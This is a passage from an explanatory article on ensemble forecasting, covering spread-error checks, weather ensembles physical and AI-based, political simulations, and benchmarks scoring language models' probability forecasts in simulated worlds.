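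Measured errors also include forecast bias and observation error, which the spread does not represent. Suppose a ten-copy temperature forecast has an average variance of 4, so its mean squared error should be 4.4, but the errors measured at weather stations average 6.6. The ensemble looks underdispersed, meaning that its spread is smaller than its errors imply. But if every forecast is 1.3 degrees too warm, that bias adds 1.7 to the mean squared error, and a thermometer error variance of 0.5 would explain the rest of the gap. The remedy would then be to subtract 1.3 degrees from each forecast without changing the spread.

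### The rank histogram

A second check is to see where the real outcome falls among the copies. The researcher sorts the ten copies from lowest to highest, which leaves eleven gaps, counting the ones below the lowest copy and above the highest. She notes which gap contains the real outcome, repeats this for many forecasts and plots how often each gap occurs. If the real outcome behaves like another copy, it is equally likely to fall in any gap, so each gap should contain about 9 per cent of the outcomes.

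If the copies have too little spread, the plot is U-shaped because the real outcome falls outside their range too often. With ten copies and the right spread, it should fall outside in 18 per cent of forecasts. This rises to 46 per cent if the real outcome has twice the standard deviation of the copies and both are normally distributed around the same mean. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle, and a bias produces a slope.

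A reliable ensemble must have a flat rank histogram and a spread that matches its error, but Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that an ensemble can pass both checks and still be wrong on almost every individual day. Suppose the predictable part of the weather has a variance of 4 and the chance part a variance of 3. A model makes the predictable part half as strong as it should be and gives the chance part a variance of 4. The mean of many copies misses half of the predictable part, which adds 1 to the average squared error, and all of the chance part, which adds 3. The total of 4 equals the copies' variance, and if the outcomes are normally distributed, the rank histogram is also flat.

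The model is still wrong, and its error matters most during extremes. When the predictable part is +4 in a given month, the copies centre on +2 and reality tends to lie near the top of the ensemble. When it is −4, reality tends to lie near the bottom, so the two errors cancel in the rank histogram. Dirkson and Buehner recommend also comparing the model's long-run mean and variance with those of reality, and the correlation among the copies with the correlation between the copies and reality. Both the variance and the correlations reveal the error here. The long-run variance is 5 in the model and 7 in reality, and the correlation is 0.20 among the copies and 0.34 between a copy and reality.

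### Why weather ensembles had too little spread

In the 1980s, researchers at ECMWF tried to make the copies differ by adding random noise to the starting values, but the copies stayed almost identical. Weather models smooth out very small features to keep the calculation stable, and Palmer recounts that this smoothing removed the noise before it could grow. Unlike the added noise, the real errors in an estimate of today's weather are correlated from place to place, and some of them grow quickly.

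ECMWF therefore calculated which patterns of change, called *singular vectors*, would grow fastest over the next two days or so, and added those to the starting state. Buizza and Richardson (2017) report in *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* that the spread then grew at a similar rate to the forecast errors. The American service instead added a random change, ran the model for some hours, scaled the resulting difference back down, and repeated this until mainly the growing patterns remained. Canada's centre, which joined in 1995, added random errors to the observations and processed each altered set into its own starting state. ECMWF adopted a similar method in 2008 alongside its singular vectors.

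Changes to the starting state represent uncertainty about today's weather, but a model also makes errors as it runs. Leutbecher and Palmer noted in 2007 that the three main global ensembles still had too little spread after about day five, possibly because they didn't represent the growth of model errors adequately. The Canadian ensemble was the first to represent these errors, using different parameter values in different copies. In 1999 ECMWF began multiplying the effects of small-scale processes, such as clouds and turbulence, by random numbers. In an early version, each patch of ten degrees by ten had its own factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which changed every three hours. A weather centre can also combine several models, or return some of the energy that a model loses at small scales. ECMWF planned to drop the energy scheme in 2018 because it no longer brought a significant benefit.

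Each remedy repairs a different fault.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the starting values | Copies that begin too much alike | Errors that the model makes as it runs |
| Random terms in the physics | Missing uncertainty about processes too small for the grid | Errors in the equations that all copies share |
| Several models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that all the models have in common |
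| Statistical correction | Average bias and average spread | Anything that past errors don't show |

Statistical correction adjusts the finished forecasts. If past errors were 20 per cent larger than the spread implied, the forecaster can widen each new ensemble around its mean by 20 per cent. This gives the right width on average, but it can make certain and uncertain days harder to tell apart. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of Brahmaputra river flow. Correction made them as reliable as a perfect ensemble, but removed information that the day-to-day changes in spread might have contained.

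Centres also adjust the size of the changes they make to the starting state until spread and error agree. When ECMWF introduced a finer model in February 2006, it reduced part of these changes by 33 per cent, according to Leutbecher's lecture slides *Ensemble forecasting*. Small differences grew more readily in the new model, and the smaller changes gave a better match. Because of this tuning, agreement between spread and error is weaker evidence that the model's physics is right.

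Tuning by this criterion alone can make forecasts worse. Suppose the predictable and the chance part of the weather both have a variance of 1, and a model makes the predictable part twice as strong as it should be while its copies have a variance of 1.5. The mean of many copies has a squared error of 2, with 1 from the exaggeration and 1 from chance. Since 2 exceeds 1.5, the ensemble seems underdispersed, and adding noise until the copies' variance reaches 2 would satisfy the check. The better correction is to halve the predicted departures from normal and reduce the copies' variance to 1. Dirkson and Buehner conclude that a forecaster can't reliably tell from underdispersion whether to add or remove spread unless the model's long-run variance is right.

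### Predicting the error of one forecast

The match between spread and error holds on average over many forecasts. Forecasters also hoped to use each day's spread to predict how wrong that day's forecast would be. The Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes argued in 1987 that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill".

Even in a perfect ensemble, the spread only loosely predicts the error of a single forecast. If the spread is 2 degrees and the outcome is normally distributed, the error will be below 0.25 degrees in one forecast in ten and above 3.3 degrees in another one in ten. A forecast with a large spread can be excellent by luck. *Ensemble Forecasting* describes the difficulty as comparing the width of a distribution with a single draw from it.

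The correlation between the spread and the size of the error is consequently low. For normal outcomes it depends only on how much the spread varies from day to day. If the standard deviation of the spread is a fraction $c$ of its average, the correlation in a perfect ensemble is

$$\frac{0.80\,c}{\sqrt{c^2 + 0.36}}.$$

With $c = 0.3$ the correlation is 0.36, and it can't exceed 0.8 however much the spread varies. For the walk after step 60 the correlation is zero, because the spread is 6.3 wherever the walker stands, even though that spread is exactly right every time. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble is bad. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, expected the spread to be most informative when it is far above or below its usual value. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*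 (2015) concludes that a forecast of the error should be a probability distribution.

A fairer test is to group forecasts with similar spreads and compare the typical error in each group with the typical spread. Leutbecher and Palmer did this for 89 ECMWF forecasts from February to April 2006. They used the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about five kilometres up, at 2,160 points in the northern mid-latitudes. They sorted the 192,240 pairs of spread and error into 20 groups of equal size. For forecasts of five to ten days, the error in each group was close to the spread. For two-day forecasts, the spread varied more between groups than the error did, so errors were smaller than the spread where the spread was large and larger where it was small.

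Some of this success comes from geography, since a forecaster can learn from old records which regions are always harder to forecast. Across all the five-day forecasts, the typical error in the group with the largest spread was about 4.5 times that in the group with the smallest. After Leutbecher and Palmer divided each spread by the average for its location, the ratio was about 2.7, which is still considerable. This smaller ratio measures what the ensemble adds to the records.

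Hurricane Katrina is an example of why changes in spread are useful. The tracks in the ensemble that ECMWF started at midnight on 26 August 2005 were widely scattered. In the ensemble started twelve hours later they were less scattered, and the storm followed a path close to the most common one. But the spread is a poor substitute for the individual copies. Palmer's example is the storm that struck southern England in October 1987 after a forecast of fairly harmless weather. A warning that the forecast was likely to be wrong would not have led anyone to expect hurricane-force gusts, but copies containing such a storm would have.

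### The signal-to-noise paradox

Seasonal forecasts can have the opposite fault, a spread larger than the error. In the signal-to-noise paradox described earlier, the ensemble mean correlates better with the real climate than with the model's own copies. In the example where the model made the predictable part of each winter half as strong as it really was, the mean of many copies has a squared error of 3.25, while the copies have a variance of 3.75. Taking square roots, the spread is 7 per cent larger than the error, and adding more noise would increase the mismatch. The forecaster should instead strengthen the ensemble mean's departures from normal and reduce the noise around it.

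The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation in winter. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2024) reviews the explanations. Models may transmit too little of the tropics' influence to higher latitudes, leave persistent weather patterns too soon, make the feedback from passing storms on the jet stream too weak, or represent the exchange between air and sea badly. Each of these errors would weaken the predictable part of the simulated winter.

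Other researchers suspect that the statistics are unreliable. The North Atlantic Oscillation seems to have been easier to forecast in some decades than in others, and the records of past forecasts are short. With 20 winters, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.17, so a gap between two correlations can easily arise by chance. However, one analysis of the Met Office's seasonal forecasts found, with more than 99 per cent certainty, that real winters did not behave like another run of the model.

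Roberts and Vitart, of ECMWF, looked for the signal-to-noise paradox in forecasts up to 46 days ahead, running 100 copies from each of 80 starting dates between 2001 and 2020. At most horizons, the forecasts of the daily North Atlantic Oscillation passed the usual checks within sampling error, yet at some the ratio of predictable components was well above 1. These findings could not both hold in a large enough sample, because if the copies have the same long-run variance as reality and their spread matches their errors, the two correlations in the ratio are equal and the ratio is exactly 1. The high daily values must therefore be partly due to chance. The evidence of a real fault was stronger for winter forecasts averaged over days 16 to 45, which had a ratio of about 1.5.

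They then used a version of the model on a coarser grid, with only 10 copies but 3,120 starting dates from 1959 to 2023. The daily forecasts were reliable at every horizon, and the ratio was about 1. This weakens the case for a permanent defect in the model, at least at these horizons, because such a defect should also show up over the longer period. It doesn't settle the question for seasonal forecasts made months ahead, where the paradox first attracted attention. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they still say the field has no consensus on the paradox's origin or interpretation.

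### AI weather ensembles

Since 2023, neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather have matched or beaten physics-based models on many standard measures, using a small fraction of the computation. The newer ones produce ensembles. At each step, Google DeepMind's GenCast turns random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later, given the two preceding states. ECMWF's AIFS-ENS mixes random numbers into its internal calculations at each six-hour step. The forecasts in an ensemble can therefore start from the same state and differ only in their random numbers, as in the simulations of epidemics and games.

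These ensembles get their spread in a different way from a physics model. ECMWF trained AIFS-ENS with a version of the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is low when an ensemble is narrow and centred close to what happened. An ensemble that is too narrow or too wide scores worse, so training pushes the spread towards the size of the real errors. A good match between spread and error is therefore partly a result of training, just as it is partly a result of tuning in older ensembles.

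*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) uses the standard summary of the match, the *spread-skill ratio*:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{root mean squared error of the ensemble mean}}.$$

The ratio of spread to error should be close to 1, and a value below 1 suggests that the ensemble is underdispersed. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (October 2026) describes an AI weather model, ASTRA, whose spread grows with the forecast horizon to match its error. Across 570 combinations of weather variable and horizon, from 12 hours to 15 days, ASTRA had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics ensemble on 560 and a smaller ensemble-mean error on 558. It was statistically indistinguishable from GenCast on 85 per cent of combinations by CRPS and on 87 per cent by ensemble-mean error.

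*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) compared the Bris model with MEPS, a regional physics-based ensemble. Bris had too little spread, but its ensemble mean was generally more accurate, except for wind speed, where the two were nearly equal. One possible reason for the low spread is that the developers trained Bris to reproduce a single best estimate of the weather from MEPS, which does not include how uncertain that estimate was. Bris would therefore be the better choice for predicting the most likely temperature, but MEPS might be better for estimating the probability of frost.

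Wind speed was also a weak point for ECMWF's AI ensemble in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), which compared 50 AI copies with 50 physics copies for wind ten metres above the ground. Before statistical correction, the physics ensemble was substantially better at every horizon. Its CRPS was lower, and its ranges contained the real wind speed at closer to the intended rate. On ECMWF's own scorecards, the AI ensemble was significantly ahead in the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes and behind only in the south. The two comparisons used different data, so neither is a safe basis for a general ranking.

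#### Tiny differences

The real atmosphere amplifies tiny disturbances, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it means that reducing the errors in a forecast's starting values brings diminishing returns. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model that makes a single forecast, does not reproduce this effect. When they started Pangu-Weather from almost identical states, the forecasts separated slowly, so an ensemble made this way would have had far too little spread. In a 2026 follow-up, they found the same in other AI models with quite different designs.

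Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data. The data record the weather only at intervals of hours and on a coarse grid, so they omit the small, fast processes through which errors first grow. The team tested this explanation by training identical networks on different amounts of output from a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. When the training data included all the variables at short intervals, the networks amplified tiny differences very quickly, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

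Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which its developers trained in four versions with different time steps. In the 24-hour version, small differences grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, small differences grew rapidly, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. The networks with long steps seem to learn the average effect of clouds and gusts on large weather systems without reproducing the clouds and gusts themselves, which would make them good at producing a single best forecast but poor at producing a realistic spread of forecasts. The researchers don't claim that the one-hour version has the true butterfly effect, partly because its differences became unrealistically large at the smallest scales.

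Models that add random numbers avoid much of this problem, because their spread doesn't depend on tiny changes at the start. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast, AIFS-ENS and two other AI models with ECMWF's physics ensemble over five days. At scales of about 4,000 kilometres and above, the differences in wind between copies were close to the physics ensemble's from the start or reached its level after about 12 hours, and then grew at the same rate. At about 400 kilometres, three of the AI ensembles had realistic differences from the first step. The differences in the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines physical equations with a neural network, started at less than a tenth of the realistic size and did not catch up.

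Large-scale spread matters most for a forecast of next week's weather, so this is encouraging. But Chen and colleagues started all the forecasts from one date, 26 June 2021, and compared them with another model rather than with the errors of real forecasts. An AI ensemble could agree with ECMWF's and share its faults. The spread-skill ratios of models like ASTRA are better evidence of whether spread matches real errors, though they are averages and may hide problems in rare situations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing small scales harm probability forecasts several weeks ahead, which depend on the copies drifting apart by the right amount.

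### Simulations of society

Weather forecasters can find and repair faults of this kind because they have thousands of outcomes to check against, while political simulations have very few. In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock still argue for simulating politics. Ian Lustick's team built V-SAFT, a program in which many simulated individuals and groups in a country respond to one another according to rules drawn from political science. In the summer of 2013, the team used it to advise the US government on policy towards Bangladesh before an election, running many possible futures and counting how they ended.

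Lustick and Tetlock treat the actual course of events as one sample from a large distribution of possible courses, which is the perfect-model assumption applied to a country. This helps correct analysts who regard whatever happened as inevitable, and the distribution can show them possibilities they had not considered. But it doesn't make the simulated frequencies correct. An election has only one real outcome, which can fall almost anywhere among the simulated outcomes without contradicting them.

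The measured size of the forecast errors is uncertain, as is a spread estimated from a limited number of copies. With 50 independent outcomes the uncertainty is about 10 per cent, so a spread that is 20 per cent too small is barely detectable. A weather centre can collect 50 outcomes within a few months, but forecasters of a country's elections, held every four or five years, would need at least two centuries. Modellers can shorten the wait by combining several countries, but they must assume that the model errs in the same way in Egypt as in Thailand.

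Lustick's team tested its models by producing quarterly reports between August 2012 and December 2013 that compared inputs, theory and output with real indicators, and by asking two regional experts whether the models made sense. These checks can expose gross errors in how a simulated country behaves, but they can't show whether an event that happens in 30 per cent of runs really had a 30 per cent chance. Some of the team's questions have no observable outcome to check against. One model estimated how civilian casualties in Syria between 2011 and 2014 would have changed if, for example, Iran had not intervened. Nobody can observe that history, so trust in the answer depends entirely on how well the model does elsewhere.

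#### Branches written by a language model

A critic can at least read the rules in V-SAFT, whereas in *WorldFork* (Wen and Gui, 2026) a language model writes the futures itself. The system takes a short description of a coming event and lists the actors, the constraints on them and the possible endings. It then writes a tree of timelines, gives each branch a share of the probability, and adds up the shares that lead to each ending.

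WorldFork was tested on 24 past events, with details masked to make the language model less likely to remember what happened. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. WorldFork scored 0.282 without branches, worse than always answering 50 per cent, and 0.214 with them. Branching gave the better forecast for 17 of the 24 events. A split at least this uneven would happen about 6 times in 100 if branching made no difference. A fixed, equal-weight average of the branched forecast and the language model's direct answer did slightly better, at 0.205.

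In a companion paper, *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui call these numbers "descriptive stress-test evidence" and say that they tried several comparisons, which makes a lucky result more likely. Masking also removes only part of the risk that the model already knew the answers. Even a clear improvement would show only that writing out possible futures helps a language model think, which is plausible, and not that the branches occur in the right proportions. When a simulated epidemic produces a large outbreak in 80 per cent of copies, that share results from the simulated infection rate. A branch in WorldFork has a 30 per cent share because the language model estimated that 30 per cent was reasonable, so the spread across branches reflects the model's own estimates of the future.

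### Rerunning a forecaster

A simpler way to get many answers from a language model is to ask it the same question several times. The answers look like an ensemble because they start from the same information and differ only by chance. But unlike a copy of a simulation, which produces one possible outcome, each rerun produces another forecast.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch gave an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 200 hard questions, eight times each. The questions dated from October 2025 and were about topics such as court cases, elections and diplomacy. In every run the agent searched a fixed collection of web pages, so it could not find anything published later, and then gave a probability. The standard deviation of the eight probabilities for each question averaged 0.08.

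This spread between runs is too small to represent the uncertainty of the outcome. On 89 questions, 45 per cent of the total, all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50 per cent. All eight were on the right side on 36 questions, and the runs disagreed about the side on the other 75. The high share of unanimous mistakes isn't typical of the agent, because Liptay and colleagues chose questions on which an earlier model had done badly. They also point out that a unanimous mistake need not be a bad forecast. If all eight runs give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, 20 per cent may still have been the right probability.

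The spread of repeated forecasts can differ greatly from the uncertainty of the outcome. Eight forecasts of exactly 20 per cent have a standard deviation of zero, while a yes-or-no outcome with that probability has a standard deviation of 0.4. Before a fair coin toss, a good forecaster answers 50 per cent every time, so her reruns agree perfectly even though the outcome is as uncertain as a yes-or-no outcome can be. When a court has reached its decision but not published it, the outcome is fixed, but the runs may still scatter widely because the forecaster finds different hints in each one.

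Disagreement among reruns measures the forecaster's inconsistency, and averaging removes most of it. If the forecasts for a question have a standard deviation of 0.08, averaging eight of them lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.006 compared with a single run, because the variance of 0.0064 shrinks to an eighth. That is roughly half the 0.012 gap between the two most accurate agents in the study's main comparison. Averaging can't correct a mistake that every run makes. When forecasting whether Nigerian university lecturers would hold a long strike, two runs both took a union leader's threats at face value and gave probabilities of 72 and 75 per cent. The union suspended its action within days and later signed an agreement with the government.

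## Scoring forecasters against the copies

An ensemble lets a researcher check whether a forecaster is right, whereas rerunning the forecaster only shows how consistent she is. If a flood happens in 300 of 1,000 copies, its probability in the simulated world is about 0.3, and the researcher can compare anyone's forecast with that number. In the real world, the researcher would only see whether the flood happened.

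### The floor and the excess score

Suppose an event has probability $q$ and a forecaster gives it probability $f$. Her Brier score is $(1-f)^2$ if the event happens and $f^2$ if it doesn't, so on average it is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = f^2 - 2qf + q = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first part, $(f-q)^2$, is the *excess score*, which comes from the forecaster's error. The second part, $q(1-q)$, is the *floor*, the expected score of a forecaster who states exactly $q$. If $q$ is 0.3, a forecaster who gives the flood a probability of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.22. The excess is 0.01 and the floor is 0.21, so chance accounts for about 95 per cent of her score.

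A good forecaster is hard to recognise when each question has only one outcome. Suppose a perfect forecaster says 0.3 and her rival says 0.4. If the flood happens, the rival's squared error is lower by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49), and if it doesn't, the perfect forecaster's is lower by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). The rival therefore wins 30 per cent of such questions. The perfect forecaster's average lead is 0.01, with a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{0.21}$, or 0.092. Over $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the lead is $0.092/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to half the lead at about 340 questions. Even then, the measured lead falls short of two standard errors about half the time. If the rival's forecasts are off by 0.05 instead of 0.1, reaching that point takes about 1,340 questions.

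A researcher who knows $q$ can calculate the excess of 0.01 from a single question, without this noise. In practice she estimates $q$ from the copies. With 1,000 copies, her estimate of $q$ is typically off by 0.014 and the measured excess by about 0.003. Averaging over 1,000 questions with one outcome each would measure the excess equally precisely. She still needs many different questions to find out whether the forecaster is good in general.

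Subtracting the floor doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions, because it lowers all their scores equally. It helps when questions differ in difficulty. An expected score of 0.22 is close to the best possible for the flood, but very poor for an event with a probability of 0.01, whose floor is about 0.01.

### Floors for other scores

Other scoring rules split in the same way.

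| Score | Floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | $q(1-q)$ | $(f-q)^2$ |
| Squared error of a single number | Variance of the copies | Squared distance from the copies' mean |
| CRPS | Half the average difference between two copies | Squared gap between the forecast and true cumulative distributions, added up over all values |
| Logarithmic score | Entropy of the outcome | Relative entropy |

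For squared error, the floor is the square of the spread, which is 40 for the walk after step 60. The forecaster in the earlier example who extrapolates the trend predicts that a walker at 6 will end at 10. This forecast has an expected squared error of 56, an excess of 16 over the floor.

The CRPS, which weather centres use to train AI ensembles, is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For each value $z$, the forecaster has in effect given a probability $F(z)$ that the outcome will be at most $z$, while the true probability is $G(z)$. Applying the Brier formula at each threshold and adding up the results gives

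$$\int \big(F(z)-G(z)\big)^2\,dz + \int G(z)\big(1-G(z)\big)\,dz.$$

The second integral equals half the average difference between two copies. For the walk after step 60, that is half of 7.1, or about 3.6. A forecaster who predicts the right mean but claims to be certain of it has an expected CRPS of 5.0, about 40 per cent above this minimum. Her excess squared error would be zero, because squared error doesn't depend on how certain she claims to be.

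The logarithmic score, measured in bits, is $-\log_2 f$ if the event happens and $-\log_2(1-f)$ if it doesn't. For the flood, the floor is 0.88 bits and the forecast of 0.4 adds an excess of 0.03. This score is more useful than the Brier score for rare events. The excess Brier score is 0.0024 both for a forecast of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.001 and for a forecast of 0.001 when it is 0.05. The excess logarithmic score is 0.07 bits for the first mistake and 0.21 for the second, because the second forecaster nearly ruled out a real danger. A forecast of exactly zero has an infinite expected score if the event is possible at all, so researchers usually limit forecasts to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

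### Early tests in simulated worlds

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, used simulated worlds to study claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Analysts make such claims whenever they draw lessons from a failure, but according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how accurate they are. Nobody can rerun history to check them, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Lee and colleagues describe the 2017 proposal, in which forecasters would read reports of Civilization games played by computer players, and rerunning the game would show who was right. IARPA credits the programme with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary doesn't include scores.

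The American military's research agency, DARPA, tested social scientists in a similar way. *The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes four simulated worlds of city life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. Separate research teams had to work out what caused what in each world, predict its future and recommend policies. They could request surveys and experiments, but only through an evaluation team, so they could not ask the programmers how a world worked. The prediction questions covered the near and distant future, and what would happen under different circumstances.

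The evaluators counted how many predictions fell within an acceptable range. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the share of acceptable predictions for the two teams that completed the whole programme. The Johns Hopkins team had both the lowest share, 4 per cent in the second round on city life, and the highest, 75 per cent in the third round on financial governance. The evaluators could not score predictions for the geopolitical simulation because of a fault in its results. The researchers found some evidence that a world's complexity and a team's understanding of its causes affected performance, but none that collecting more data helped.

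These percentages don't separate a team's errors from chance. In the walk after step 60, even the best possible forecast comes within 2 of the end point only 36 per cent of the time. A team that scored 36 per cent on such a question would have done as well as possible, but the same score on an almost predictable outcome would be poor. The questions also differed between worlds, so the percentages don't show which world was harder to understand. In the round in which 4 per cent of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions fell within the acceptable range, all of its policy recommendations for city life did. Choosing a policy that works may be much easier than predicting exactly what it will do.

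The first published version of ForecastBench-Sim also gave each question only one outcome. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues tested language models on 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 Freeciv games, continuing each game once to find the answers. More capable models generally had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.48. But a single war can decide dozens of questions about the same game, so the 4,655 answers contain much less information than 4,655 independent answers would. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about two games, and their average forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over all the answer options. Lee and colleagues suggested rerunning each game many times as a future improvement.

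### Three simulations and 24 language models

In the November 2026 version, Lee and colleagues made this change and added two simulations. In September, they tested 24 models, ranging from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable. Each had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many public tests. The models received a written report on each simulated world and answered without web search. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting that each model offered, so the results don't show how well the models forecast with more reasoning.

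For comparison, Lee and colleagues built simple baselines from the other simulated worlds. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline is the *base rate*, the average probability of the same kind of event at the same horizon in the other worlds. For a quantity, it is the current value plus the changes that occurred in those worlds. For questions about an extra fact or a vaccination, the baseline ignores the new information.

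The table shows how many models had a lower excess score than the baseline. The last column gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. It would be 1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

| Questions | Models that beat the baseline | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| City: events with probability 0.05 to 0.95 | 17 of 24 | 0.80 |
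| City: rarer events | 16 of 24 | 0.75 |
| City: quantities | 11 of 24 | 0.82 |
| Freeciv: events with probability 0.05 to 0.95 | 0 of 24 | 0.18 |
| Freeciv: rarer events | 9 of 24 | 0.34 |
| Freeciv: quantities | 0 of 24 | 0.59 |
| Freeciv: events, after learning one fact | 0 of 24 | 0.38 |
| Epidemic without vaccination | 19 of 24 | 0.75 |
| Epidemic with vaccination | 23 of 23 | 0.67 |

Combining all nine sets gives a correlation of 0.86 with capability. The combined ranking also agrees closely with two rankings based on real events, Metaculus FutureEval (0.90) and Prophet Arena (0.86), but much less with a third, ForecastBench (0.37).

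#### Rare events in a city

The 940 rare-event questions about the city simulator Micropolis included whether a nuclear meltdown would happen within five years. The average true probability was 0.015, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. More capable models overestimated less. Every model did worse than a constant forecast of 0.05, which had an average excess of 0.035 bits. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average excess of 0.048 bits.

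Part of the overestimate arises because Lee and colleagues selected these events for their low true probabilities, information the models did not have. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but a meltdown has a probability of 0.01 in one and 0.19 in the other. The best forecast for both is 0.10, which is ten times too high for the first city, the only one that qualifies as a rare-event question. The constant forecast of 0.05 has an unfair advantage because it uses the fact that no probability in the set exceeds 0.05.

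The instructions may also have affected the forecasts. Lee and colleagues told the models they would be judged by the Brier score, but measured the rare-event forecasts in bits. Lowering a forecast from 0.05 to the true probability of 0.015 improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.001, so a model has little reason to be careful about small probabilities.

#### The strategy game

In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues chose 750 questions so that true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 were about equally common. The base rate had an excess Brier score of 0.074, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a worse score of 0.103. The models' forecasts averaged 0.31, although the true probabilities averaged 0.50, and they hardly distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. The correlation between forecast and true probability was 0.19 for all models together and 0.27 for the best one, compared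 with 0.47 for the base rate.

The base rate used 1,000 copies of each of the seven other games, which the models didn't have. Losing to it therefore shows that the models lack knowledge of how Freeciv games usually develop, but doesn't prove that they misread the reports. A constant forecast of 0.5, which uses no other games, also beat every model on these questions. That forecast benefits from the even selection of probabilities, but it still beat every model when Lee and colleagues weighted the questions to correct for this.

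Only the nine models that gave low probabilities to everything beat the base rate on rare events. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on rare events and 22nd on the main set, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the main set and 18th on rare events. On 50 further questions about events with a probability of at least 0.95, no model beat a constant forecast of 0.5. A test of only rare events would have rewarded models for giving low probabilities to everything.

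For quantities such as the number of cities a civilization would capture, the models gave five percentiles. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain 90 per cent of the copies' outcomes, but it contained between 22 and 77 per cent, depending on the model. A range can miss outcomes because it is too narrow or in the wrong place, and here the forecasts were often too low. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but at turn 210 they did so 56 per cent of the time on average. Most quantities grow strongly after turn 60, and hardly any captures had happened by then, so other games were a better guide than the report. The baseline built from those games had an excess of 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the best model.

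Lee and colleagues also told the models one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilization had gained at least four cities, and then repeated an earlier question. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 0.05, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they often got the size of the change wrong, sometimes moving too far and sometimes not far enough, and overall the forecasts did not improve. The forecasts became clearly worse when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, for example when a model learned that a civilization had lost three cities and had to forecast how many it had.

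#### Epidemics with and without vaccination

The epidemic results are easier to interpret because the floor is low, which means chance accounted for only a small part of the models' errors. In the region with the least contagious disease, the copies had a median of 1,669 new infections by day 40. The floor was 52 people, and the median model's excess was about 136. In the region with the most contagious disease, the floor was 7 and the median excess was about 58.

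The copies start from the full state, so their score is a floor that forecasters who see only the report may not be able to reach. Still, evidence suggests that the models could have done better with the report alone. Lee and colleagues also scored a forecast that used the result of the standard epidemic equations for every percentile. These equations need only the report's numbers. Only 7 of the 24 models beat this forecast, even though it was penalized for ignoring chance.

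In the second set of questions, a vaccine that cuts the risk of infection per exposure by 95 per cent reached 25, 50 or 90 per cent of the population on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat the baseline, which ignored the vaccine. The average excess, on a scale that combines both horizons, was 1.08 at 25 per cent coverage, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 0.34 at 90 per cent. High coverage leaves less room for error because there are fewer infections to forecast. In the least contagious region, it reduced the median number of new infections by day 40 from 1,669 to 55.

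These scores measure how well a model forecasts the vaccinated epidemic, not how well it forecasts the vaccine's effect. For example, a model might forecast 1,000 infections without the vaccine and 400 with it, a reduction of 600. If the true numbers are 1,600 and 400, its forecast for the vaccinated region is exact, but it predicts only half of the true reduction of 1,200.

### Do more capable models forecast worse?

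Six months before the November results, the same research group reported that more capable models make worse long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 28 models on six quantities in Freeciv, including treasury, territory and population. They continued each game once. Capability and accuracy correlated at 0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest.

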